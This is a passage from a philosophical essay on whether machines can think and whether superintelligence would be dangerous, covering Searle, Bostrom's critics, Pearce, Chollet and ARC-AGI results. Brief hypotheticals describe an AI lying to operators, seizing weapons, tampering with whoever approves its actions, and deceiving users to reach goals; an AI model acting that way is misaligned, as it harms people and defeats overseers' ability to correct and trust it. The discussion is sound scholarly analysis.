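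Searle held that machines can think, although people often take him to have argued that they cannot. He wrote that machines can obviously think, because humans are machines of a kind, and that an artificial machine could too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He thought that whether something other than nerve cells could have those powers was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can work without chlorophyll. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, he claimed to have shown that running a program does not by itself guarantee a mind, and he denied having shown that "a computer can't be conscious". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his aim more broadly, as showing that digital computers can never understand language or think.

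### Computation as observer-relative

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that computers manipulate symbols. About ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he decided that this conceded too much. There are no 0s and 1s inside a computer, only changing voltages that engineers treat as 0 in one range and 1 in another. Engineers could have used water pressure or trained pigeons instead, because a computer only has to go through states that someone can interpret as symbols. A carburettor couldn't be made of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. Searle concluded that computation is observer-relative, meaning that it exists only because someone interprets or uses a thing in a certain way.

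Searle wrote that, on the loosest definition of computation, even the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the structure of the program. He thought a stricter definition could probably rule out the wall, but his main point was that someone has to assign symbols to physical states before there is any computation. He had used the Chinese room to argue that symbols do not give a system meanings, and here he added that physical processes do not even amount to symbols until a person interprets them.

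Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, agrees that somebody must make this assignment, but objects to what Searle infers from it. A property can be absent from physics without depending on observers. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone thinks of it as a pump, although pumping may not be reducible to physics. Similarly, a computer keeps computing when nobody is thinking about it, because it is a historical fact that its designers matched voltages to digits. Preston compares this to money, which has its status because a central bank once gave it that status. On this account, whether a device is a computer has an objective answer, and computers literally compute.

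Preston's objection weakens Searle's case against machine intelligence. If a property can depend on people and still be real, Searle cannot show that a computer lacks real intelligence just by showing that its computation depends on people. He would need a separate argument about intelligence, such as the Chinese room, but if he relies on that, observer-relativity adds little.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

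Searle put these ideas to use in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review of Bostrom's book and one by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that appeared in October 2014. His reasoning about Bostrom can be set out in five steps:

1. Some things exist whatever anyone thinks about them, such as mountains. Others exist only because people treat them in a certain way, such as money.
2. The electrical activity in a computer is like the mountains. Its computation is like the money, and so are any intelligence, motivation and agency that people attribute to it.
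3. So, literally speaking, computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".
4. A superintelligence could be malicious only if its motives were real, and without consciousness they cannot be.
5. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves".

The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Searle compares a person adding 2 and 2 with a pocket calculator doing the same. He wrote that the person's computation is real and independent of any observer, while the calculator's depends on human interpretation and has "no psychological reality at all". He took the same view of Deep Blue, arguing that it did not literally play chess because it was conscious of nothing, whereas Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess.

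Several of these steps are open to dispute. Preston's objection applies to the move from "depends on people" to "not literally there". In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complained that Searle drew a conclusion about every possible computer from a comparison between human thought and a spell-checking program. Others supported Searle. McGinn (2014), in a letter about the review, praised him for exposing a confusion between information that is really in a system and information that people project onto it. Pietarinen, in *What Your Computer Still Can't Know*, defended the review by arguing that information belongs to signs linked with minds that interpret them. But even if Searle and his supporters are right about everything up to the fourth step, it does not follow that people are safe.

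### From "no real motives" to "no danger"

The conclusion also requires that a system without real motives cannot produce the outputs of a system that has them. Otherwise, a computer without malice could still do everything that a malicious superintelligence would do, such as lying to its operators and seizing weapons.

The Chinese room thought experiment assumes that a man who understands no Chinese can give answers as good as a native speaker's by following rules. In the robot version, he moves the robot's arms without knowing that it has any. If his rules made the robot hit a bystander with a hammer, the bystander would be injured, even though neither the man nor the robot had meant to hit anyone.

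In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* Searle said that the answer to whether a computer can simulate the brain's operations is "obviously" yes. He added that an ordinary computer behaves exactly as if it were following rules, so for practical purposes it makes no difference that it isn't really following them. These statements make it harder to argue, in his defence, that he assumed a perfect program in the Chinese room only for the sake of argument and doubted that anyone could write one. Anyone who argues that machines without minds will perform worse, as the philosopher David Pearce does, needs evidence about performance, which the Chinese room cannot provide.

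Searle might have answered that simulating something is different from doing it. In the review he contrasted an artificial heart, which pumps blood, with a computer model of a heart, which does not. He thought a computer model of a brain would likewise only simulate consciousness. Ned O'Gorman replied in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that even an artificial heart copies a real one only in some respects, and may not, for example, skip a beat in a moment of terror. So it matters which respects we have in mind. A model of a heart can't keep a patient alive, but a model of a chess player can win a real game, because its moves can be played on a real board. Messages, designs and orders produced by a simulation can also be used in the real world. For example, a real drone can carry out an order from a simulated general.

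Observer-relativity is no reason to dismiss the danger either. Banknotes would no longer buy anything if everyone stopped treating them as money, but a self-driving car could still run someone over if everyone stopped regarding its circuits as a computer. People fear the physical effects of superintelligence, and Searle accepted that the electrical processes in a computer are real whatever anyone thinks of them.

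Bostrom had already said in his endnote that true intentionality was irrelevant to his concerns. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, notes that Searle never mentions the passage. MIRI also explains why Bostrom's argument does not depend on malice. He was worried about a system that becomes very good at planning and science and whose goal leads it to treat people as resources or competition. An invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. MIRI quotes a similar reply by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, whose concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. A machine that skillfully pursues a badly specified goal may do great damage to things the specification left out.

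Searle had written that in building an artificial brain, the inner processes matter and the external behaviour does not. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He listed dangers that need no malice, including a machine that learns to change whatever approves of its actions. If people give the approval, it might change them. He also thought that rivals would use superintelligent machines against each other and neglect the risks while competing.

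Searle recognised that behaviour is often all that matters. If a computer can fly aeroplanes and win at chess, he asked in the review, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" He made an exception for malice, because a malicious superintelligence would need real motives. That exception is reasonable for anyone who fears malice. But Bostrom feared that a superintelligence would kill people, and a machine that pursues some other goal with enough skill could do that without hating them.

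Floridi conceded the most. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, and said they are no cleverer than a toaster. He still thought they outperform people at more and more tasks, and that the pressing problem is what they are becoming able to do.

### Beliefs and meaning in language models

Philosophers now often ask Searle's questions about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some have reached more sceptical conclusions than he did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), for example, argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's sentences mean nothing.

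Hattiangadi and Schoubye start their argument with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the cricket bat, because what she meant depends partly on her intention. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a language model has no such intentions, so when it produces the same sentence, there is no fact about which kind of bat the sentence refers to. They extend this point to all words, because any word could have meant something else and a speaker's intention helps determine which language or dialect it belongs to. For example, "boot" can refer to part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English.

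Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the outputs of language models are meaningless, the models are no less useful or dangerous. They accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs. If someone can learn how a machine works from a meaningless text, they can presumably also learn how to sabotage it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Grindrod's proposal for how a model's words could have meaning, which uses Ruth Millikan's theory that words have functions. On this proposal, the words can be about the world if the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and things outside it. The paper replies that this would not show that the model does the mapping intentionally or that it has a mind. It finds no strong evidence that AI systems have genuine intentionality. Searle could accept Grindrod's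 result about words and keep his own view about minds.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on his review. Searle called it unrealistic to expect computers to act on their own beliefs and desires, on the grounds that machinery has none. The paper examines whether a model's outputs fit together well enough that attributing beliefs to it helps predict what it will do. This often did not work for early language models, but it works well for highly capable ones. The paper leaves open whether these are real beliefs, and a sceptic could accept all its findings and still deny that they are. But the findings undermine Searle's reason for dismissing such predictions. If attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behaviour, a forecaster can do so whether or not the beliefs are real.

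This matters because, as the paper points out, people define deception and scheming by AI models in terms of beliefs and intentions. Someone who agrees with Searle might therefore say that no language model has ever deceived anyone. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) suggests a way to keep the two questions apart. It distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from embodied and conscious human understanding. It denies that language models have the human kind, and recommends using words like "belief" and "intention" only for carefully specified functional roles. A person could then report that a model gave its users false information whenever this helped it reach its goal, and leave open whether it had lied in the full sense.

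### What "all by themselves" can mean

Searle's conclusion is most defensible as a claim about agency and responsibility. In the review he said it was easy to imagine robots programmed by a conscious mind "to kill every recognizable human in sight", but he found it unrealistic that computers would intentionally set out to do this on their own. If only beings with minds can intend things, and no computer has a mind, then every killing by a computer is either something people did or an accident.

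There is some sense in this view. Gray (2015), in *Killer Thinking Machines Keep Human Consciences Clean*, observed that guns and bombs have no minds, so we blame the people who use them. A machine with enough of a mind to choose to kill might be blamed instead of its users. If Searle is right, running a program cannot by itself give a computer such a mind, so a company could not excuse itself by saying that its system had decided to hurt someone. O'Gorman thought that people often treat computers as though they believe and act, and that this is already a greater danger than truly intelligent machines, and Searle's view would give people a reason to stop doing so.

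But the defence removes most of the reassurance. A thermostat turns on the heating by itself, in the sense that nobody has to be in the room. Searle insisted that thermostats have no beliefs, and he would presumably have said that they don't decide anything either, but the house still gets warm. People who worry about superintelligence fear that machines will cause a catastrophe by themselves in this everyday sense, without anyone ordering it or being able to stop it. Searle's argument only rules out that the machines would be responsible for it.

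His killer robots also have a programmer who wants people dead, but a catastrophe can happen without one. MIRI gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012, faulty code in its trading algorithms made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and lost the firm $440 million. Neither the code nor the programmers were malicious. Someone may have been careless, but identifying that person would not have undone the loss.

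### What depends on whether machines have minds

Searle's question about minds does not settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, but other important questions depend on it, such as whether the machine would have interests of its own. MIRI says that learning that an AI was conscious would not necessarily change its likely effects on people, but would oblige us to care about its happiness and well-being. Similarly, it says that we can work out how to stay safe around bears without knowing whether they are conscious, but the answer affects how we ought to treat them.

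Whether an advanced AI has a mind could also affect which safety measures are acceptable. If it has no experiences, people can confine it, rewrite its goals or switch it off without wronging it. If it can suffer, or has an interest in continuing to exist, any of these might seriously harm it, and people would have to weigh that harm against the danger it poses. People who disagree about whether it is conscious might therefore disagree about whether to switch it off, even though it would be equally dangerous either way.

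Responsibility also depends on what a machine is like inside, though consciousness alone would not be enough. A bear may well be conscious, but we don't hold it morally responsible for an attack. To blame a machine as we blame a person, we would probably want it to understand what it was doing and be able to recognise reasons not to do it. If this has to be understanding in Searle's sense, then no program could make a machine responsible. Someone who thinks functional understanding is enough could hold the same machine responsible.

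The largest question is whether a future of such machines would contain anyone conscious. Suppose that machines replace humanity, make discoveries, build cities and write moving descriptions of their feelings. By a functional definition, this future contains a great deal of intelligence. It may also contain many good lives if the machines are conscious, but if Searle is right and they have only the right programs, there may be nobody to enjoy anything. Both futures would look the same from outside, so we could not tell them apart by measuring intelligence from outputs.

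People who hope to survive by having their brains scanned and emulated face the same uncertainty. The emulation might describe their childhood, greet their friends and insist that it was conscious. Searle would expect this behaviour whether or not it was conscious, since its program would reproduce what the person would have said. He held that we attribute minds to dogs and apes partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. An emulation on a digital computer would give us only the first reason. Searle allowed that an artificial brain made of different material might be conscious if it duplicated the right causal powers, but added that nobody yet knows which parts of the brain's biochemistry are essential. Until somebody does, engineers could build an artificial brain that passed every behavioural test and still not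 know whether it had a mind.

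## Views on which a missing inner property would limit what machines can do

Searle expected a machine without a mind to produce the same outputs as one with a mind, so a machine's good performance would not refute him. Other critics think that machines lack something they need to perform well. If these critics are right, machines will fall short even under a functional definition of intelligence, so saying that only outputs matter does not answer them. But they have to explain how the missing property limits performance, and a machine that performed well without it would show that they are wrong.

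### Understanding, bodies and culture

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield fears that AI will lack understanding. This could plausibly limit what machines can do, because people who have only memorised a procedure can't adapt it to a new case as people who understand it can. Machines without understanding should then do well on familiar problems and badly on unfamiliar ones. Consistent success on problems unlike anything in a machine's training would count against this view.

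Chalmers replied that his argument still works with "understanding" in place of "intelligence", but this substitution weakens the equivalence premise. If intelligence means behaviour, an emulation that behaves like a person is intelligent by definition, whereas Searle would deny that it understands anything. But Greenfield can't use Searle's answer to predict that machines will fail. If understanding affects what people do, an emulation that does the same things in every situation has whatever understanding contributes to behaviour. If understanding has no effect, machines can perform just as well without it. She would need an argument about brains or computers to show that no computer could reproduce a person's behaviour.

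Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, thinks that AI will lack a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explained in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) how this might limit performance. He argued that people's bodily skills let them notice what matters in a situation without consulting rules. If programmers tried to replace these skills with rules, they would need further rules for when to apply each one, and the list would never end. Dreyfus therefore expected AI programs to cope with games, where the rules fix what is relevant, and to struggle in everyday situations. He was largely right about the hand-written programs of his time. Later systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write the list, and chatbots now follow conversations about almost anything without a body.

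Chalmers thought engineers could supply a body and a culture, if necessary by simulating them along with the brain, although this would take more computing power. He gave a "seat-of-the-pants" estimate that people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for the rest of the brain's important structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings. Heylighen had also suggested that an AI without values would slow down instead of exploding. His only reason for thinking an AI would lack values was that values require a rich environment, so Chalmers thought an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem.

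Even so, a need for bodies could slow an intelligence explosion. A robot that learns by handling objects can't practise faster than the objects move, however fast its processor is. Simulated objects can move faster, but then the robot learns only what the simulation gets right. This threatens Chalmers's claim that AI+ and AI++ would come "soon after" AI more than his claim that they are possible.

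### Arguments from the limits of computation

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could do everything people can. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that the rules cannot prove. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true, so the human mind does not work by such a set of rules. In his view, a computer running a program does, so it must miss something that people can see. Penrose drew a similar conclusion and looked for a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate.

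The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the sentence is true only if she knows the rules are consistent, and that nobody could be sure of that for a program as complicated as a human mind. Turing remarked in 1950 that people had asserted, but not proved, that the human intellect is free of such limits. Chalmers also thinks arguments of this kind fail.

Even if Lucas were right, a machine could be unable to prove one peculiar sentence and still outdo people at science and strategy. Penrose's view threatens the prediction more, because he thought that mathematical understanding in general depends on something computers lack. If he were right, we wouldn't expect computers to do original mathematics at the highest level, but they now do. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's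 model Claude.

Selmer Bringsjord, another of Chalmers's commentators, classified systems by what they can compute. Ordinary computers are at the level of Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. A system at a higher level could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as working out for every program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that a system at the lower level can never create one at the higher level, so ordinary AI cannot lead to AI++. He also argued that humans are at the higher level and AI is not, so AI cannot even match them.

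Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously within a single computational level. If people are at the level of Turing machines, then mice, apes and Einstein are all at that level, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. Bringsjord's main argument therefore depends on defining intelligence as computational level. Someone who adopted that definition could deny that any ordinary computer was more intelligent than a mouse, whatever the computer achieved, but would learn nothing from this about what the computer could do.

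Chalmers also questioned the claim that a lower-level system can never create a higher-level one. The mathematics rules this out only for a machine limited to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can simulate, an AI might discover them and direct the building of a device that uses them. If human brains already use such processes, human engineers might learn to use them too. Bringsjord's case for a human advantage would be much stronger if people could reliably solve some class of problems that no Turing machine can. An ordinary computer that outdid people in every field would show that performing at our level doesn't require that ability.

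### Pearce on unified experience

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expects intelligence to increase dramatically, mainly in people. He predicts that humans will edit their own genes with the help of computers, become more intelligent and use that intelligence to improve themselves further. He doubts that digital computers could do the same on their own, because he thinks they lack unified conscious experience.

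Pearce describes what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence by six provisional criteria. One is the mathematical, linguistic and rule-following ability that IQ tests measure, and he agrees that faster computers bring more of it. He is less sure that they bring the other five:

- combining perceptions into a unified simulation of the surroundings
- having a self to which the intelligence belongs
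- understanding other minds
- telling what is important from what is trivial
- reasoning and solving problems in many states of consciousness, including dreams

Pearce regards the unified simulation as the foundation. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different parts of the brain process its colour, edges and motion, but the person sees a single moving ball. The question of how this happens is called the binding problem. He points out that people suffer badly when binding breaks down after a brain injury. Some can see only one object at a time, and others cannot see motion.

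Pearce conjectures that binding is a quantum effect. On this view, the brain passes through quantum-coherent states in extremely rapid sequence, and in each one many parts of the brain form a single physical state. A classical digital computer has no such states, so Pearce considers it a mere collection of parts with no unified experience and no self to improve. He predicts that such computers will never be conscious in any significant way, or run software "smart enough to understand their ignorance".

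Pearce thinks this would limit machines' performance in two areas. The first is coping with a changing environment in real time. He compares running a human-like simulation of the world on a classical computer to factoring a 1,500-digit number on one, and thinks both would take far too long. The second is dealing with people. He thinks a machine without experience could not understand human minds from the inside. It would have to calculate what people will do from the physics of their brains, which would take longer than the age of the universe, so a hostile AI would be vulnerable to human cunning.

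Pearce acknowledges that his quantum conjecture is not a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that heat in the brain destroys large-scale quantum coherence within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which many scientists think is too short for useful computation. Pearce offers no direct evidence that brains use coherent quantum states.

Pearce's evidence from brain injuries shows that people need to combine information about colour, shape and movement, but it doesn't show that consciousness does the combining. A driverless car can combine data from cameras and other sensors to track many moving objects at once, but that doesn't mean the car experiences anything. If consciousness contributes something more than the combined information, Pearce needs to identify a task that requires it.

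A machine could also learn patterns in what people say and do, without sharing their experience or simulating every particle in their brains. Pearce grants that statistics can predict, with some mistakes, that a man will walk to the bus stop again today, and even how stock markets will behave. He thinks this falls short of what a machine would need to surpass people in every important field. He may be right, but if a machine that only learned patterns could negotiate with or deceive people better than any human, that would be strong evidence against his view.

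The claim that a computer has no self to improve resembles an objection by Igor Aleksander, another of Chalmers's commentators. Aleksander thought that designing a system with more than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of human psychology. Chalmers answered that people could emulate a brain without much theoretical understanding and study it afterwards, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce intelligence in a quite different way. A program that rewrites its own code must have some way to test whether the new version works better, but it isn't obvious that this requires a self.

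Even if Pearce is right about the brain, engineers might build machines that use the same quantum effects. His argument would then apply only to classical digital computers, not to artificial intelligence in general. Chalmers made this kind of reply to Bringsjord, and it works at least as well against Pearce, who expects people to use quantum supercomputers later this century.

Pearce qualified his prediction, writing that it is probably safest to be agnostic about whether robots will ever match people at simulating the world and reading minds in most everyday settings. He also thought a machine without experience could be dangerous. Someone might program it to turn all the matter in the world into something blissful or something terrible, and it could do so "without the slightest insight" into what it was doing.

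### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet thought the limits on machines would come from outside them. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence is situational, meaning that a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt would not make a factory more productive. He expected AI to keep improving, but only as civilisation improved around it.

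Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments did not rule out an explosion, not that one would happen.

Chollet claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no method of solving problems does better than chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems, because it contains patterns. He illustrated this with ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

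- One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. It does perfectly if that happens to be the coin's bias, and it never learns otherwise.
- Another follows Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives heads a chance of 5/6. Within a couple of hundred tosses it does almost as well as the first predictor on the 73% coin, and it can also learn that another coin lands heads only 7% of the time.
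- A person can notice that a sequence runs heads, tails, tails over and over. Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads.

Each of these can handle more kinds of sequence than the one before. None would have an advantage if every sequence were equally likely, but in our world some sequences are more likely than others. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) makes a similar point about physical fitness. If we measured fitness by what a body could do at an average place in the solar system, every human would score zero, since nobody could do anything in outer space. But some people are clearly fitter than others at the things people do on Earth.

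The theorem therefore doesn't stop one system from being much more capable than another in our world. Chollet also argued for specialisation by saying that a human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to control its limbs. Yudkowsky thought that people using their full intelligence and a set of controls could learn to operate an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. He agreed that any system needs some experience to learn a new task, but that might be three days rather than three decades.

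Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky added that even these people had brains of almost the same size and design as everyone else's, so we can learn little from them about what a very different mind could do. The fact that the most intelligent chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon.

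The chimpanzee comparison shows that a difference in brains can matter enormously, but culture matters too. Chollet pointed out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and little knowledge to learn from. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. But an AI could begin with much of what people have written, so the need for culture would limit it less than it limited a clever person in the Stone Age.

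Chollet argued that the people who build AI depend on knowledge and tools that billions of others created. He concluded that a superhuman AI would be no more able to design a better AI by itself than a single person is. Yudkowsky answered with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It became far better than the best human players, who drew on centuries of accumulated knowledge. He also mentioned a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who, led by four chess masters, chose their moves together in an online forum.

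These examples refute any general rule that one system can't outdo a civilisation, but they don't show that AI research is like Go. A computer can play a game of Go in moments and determine the winner every time, while researchers may need weeks and a lot of computing power to find out whether an idea for a better AI works. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion needs to argue that AI systems could run such experiments quickly enough, or learn more from each one.

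Chollet's strongest argument was about bottlenecks. He noted that many systems already improve themselves. Better manufacturing robots can make better manufacturing robots, and scientific knowledge helps scientists discover more. But he thought such systems improve at a steady rate instead of exploding, because when one part gets better, another part holds the whole system back.

Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially, and that some feedback loops, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, are much faster than others. He suggested that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might speed up only fifty times. That would still be a huge change. But he broadly agreed that scientific progress had been roughly linear in recent history, which he blamed on human bureaucracies. This is a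 substantial concession, because Chollet regarded science as possibly the closest thing to a self-improving AI. An economy that grows by a few per cent a year is also growing exponentially, but most people would not call that an explosion.

If bottlenecks such as experiments, energy or factories hold back each new generation of machines, the proportionality thesis may fail however intelligence is defined, whether as understanding, efficient learning or good outputs. An AI that improved AI much faster than human researchers could, while the rest of the economy stayed much the same, would be evidence against Chollet.

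### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed a definition that does allow for degrees of general intelligence. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can give a system almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or training it on enough data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. To assess it, we need to know three things besides how skilled the system becomes:

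- Priors are what the system already had that helps with the task, such as knowledge its designers built in.
- Experience is how much relevant information the system received while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system practised. It is low if the shortest program that handles the practice examples also solves the test, and high if that program leaves most of the solution to be worked out.

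In simplified form, for a system that reaches a given level of skill,

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Chollet's full formula includes the level of skill and averages over different tasks and ways of learning them. He expressed the three quantities using the lengths of the shortest programs that solve a task, the same idea Legg and Hutter used for their weights.

Suppose two systems, A and B, become equally good at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. A began with priors of 0.1 and used experience of 0.2, while B began with priors of 0.5 and used experience of 0.4. A's efficiency is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and B's is 0.6/(0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67. On this task A counts as three times as intelligent, although someone who saw only the results could not tell the two apart.

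Chollet's definition is therefore not purely functional. Learning is a functional achievement, and the formula doesn't require consciousness, but applying it requires knowing what the system contained at the start and what it has experienced since. A huge table of stored answers gets no credit, because all of its skill comes from what its makers put in. AlphaGo Zero also looks less impressive by this standard than by its results. It began with only the rules of Go, but it played about 4.9 million games in three days of training, far more than any person could play in a lifetime. Its lower rating by this standard doesn't affect its ability to beat a human opponent.

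Learning efficiency, like other ratios of achievement to resources, is a poor guide to danger on its own. It matters most for tasks where data is scarce, such as fighting a new disease or responding to a move that no opponent has tried before. A machine that needed millions of examples of everything would have a serious weakness in such tasks.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a later post in which Chollet described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He may be right that no learner can extract more from its data than the data contains. But this only limits what a system can learn from a given amount of experience. A nearly perfect learner could still learn more by running faster, running as many copies and sharing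 what each copy learned. Towell agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not like height but thinks the rest of the post is mostly wrong.

### The ARC tests

Chollet also created the ARC-AGI tests to measure something close to this kind of efficiency. In both the original puzzles and the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. In line with Chollet's definition, the puzzles require only basic knowledge, for example about objects and counting, so that extra priors help as little as possible. The few examples provide very little experience, and different puzzles have different rules, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

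ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, considers efficiency part of intelligence, so its *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. Entrants in the yearly contest have to work within fixed limits on computing. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the target for 2026 was 85% on a private set of puzzles within those limits.

The best entry in the previous contest scored 24%, far below this target, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in the results released on December 4, 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%. Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

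*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses a language model that anyone can download, and it ran for twelve hours on four graphics processors without internet access. Several copies of the model write small programs that might turn one grid into the other and test them on the examples. A further step inspects the results and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

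ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans can solve all the games. Its scores for AI models depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. An adapter from the model's provider also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Faisal and ARC Prize give these scores:

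| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%.

OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory earlier. One of the settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) retained the model's reasoning, and the other condensed long conversations. In his response, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out software made specially for the test but considered general settings fair if they were available to everyone who used the model through OpenAI's programming interface.

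This rule seems right, and it fits his 2017 essay. If human intelligence resides largely in tools outside the brain, a machine's memory system should count as part of the machine. The models had been missing something that limited their performance, but engineers could supply it by changing two settings. Chalmers also replied to Heylighen that engineers could add what was missing, in that case a body, though this takes more work than changing a setting.

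The scores are also relevant to Greenfield's worry about understanding. These games are new to the models, and nobody explains the rules. GPT-6 Astra worked them out by exploring, wrote them down as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. More reasoning before each move also made the model cheaper to run. In the standard setup, the highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000, while the medium setting scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000 because the model took more actions. Even if the model didn't really understand the games, that didn't stop it from learning unfamiliar ones, which is where a lack of understanding should have shown. Pearce's claim about real-time performance is harder to test with these games because they are simple and turn-based.

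ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra meets that standard for these games if we count only actions. But it had already learned from an enormous amount of text, and Chollet's formula would count any of that learning that helped against it. People also begin with a great deal of relevant experience, so it is hard to say which has the advantage. Faisal mentions that a small model trained from scratch, with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is well below the leaders' scores, but it suggests that some of the skill doesn't require a large language model's general knowledge.

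*François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024) reports Chollet's argument that language models would never be truly intelligent in the usual sense, though he thought other approaches to AI might be. He can still say that a language model alone is not enough, and that systems like Frieder's succeed because they also write, test and revise programs. This would limit language models used alone but not machines in general, since engineers can combine a language model with whatever else it needs.

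Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, will test another ability that machines may lack: coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. Chollet and his colleagues have always intended the series to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning, so replacing a test that machines have mastered fits that purpose. But critics can't keep treating each new gap as a permanent limit. If they think machines will never invent, they need to explain what prevents it, as Dreyfus at least tried to do for bodies and Pearce for experience.

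## The view that there is no single quantity to grow

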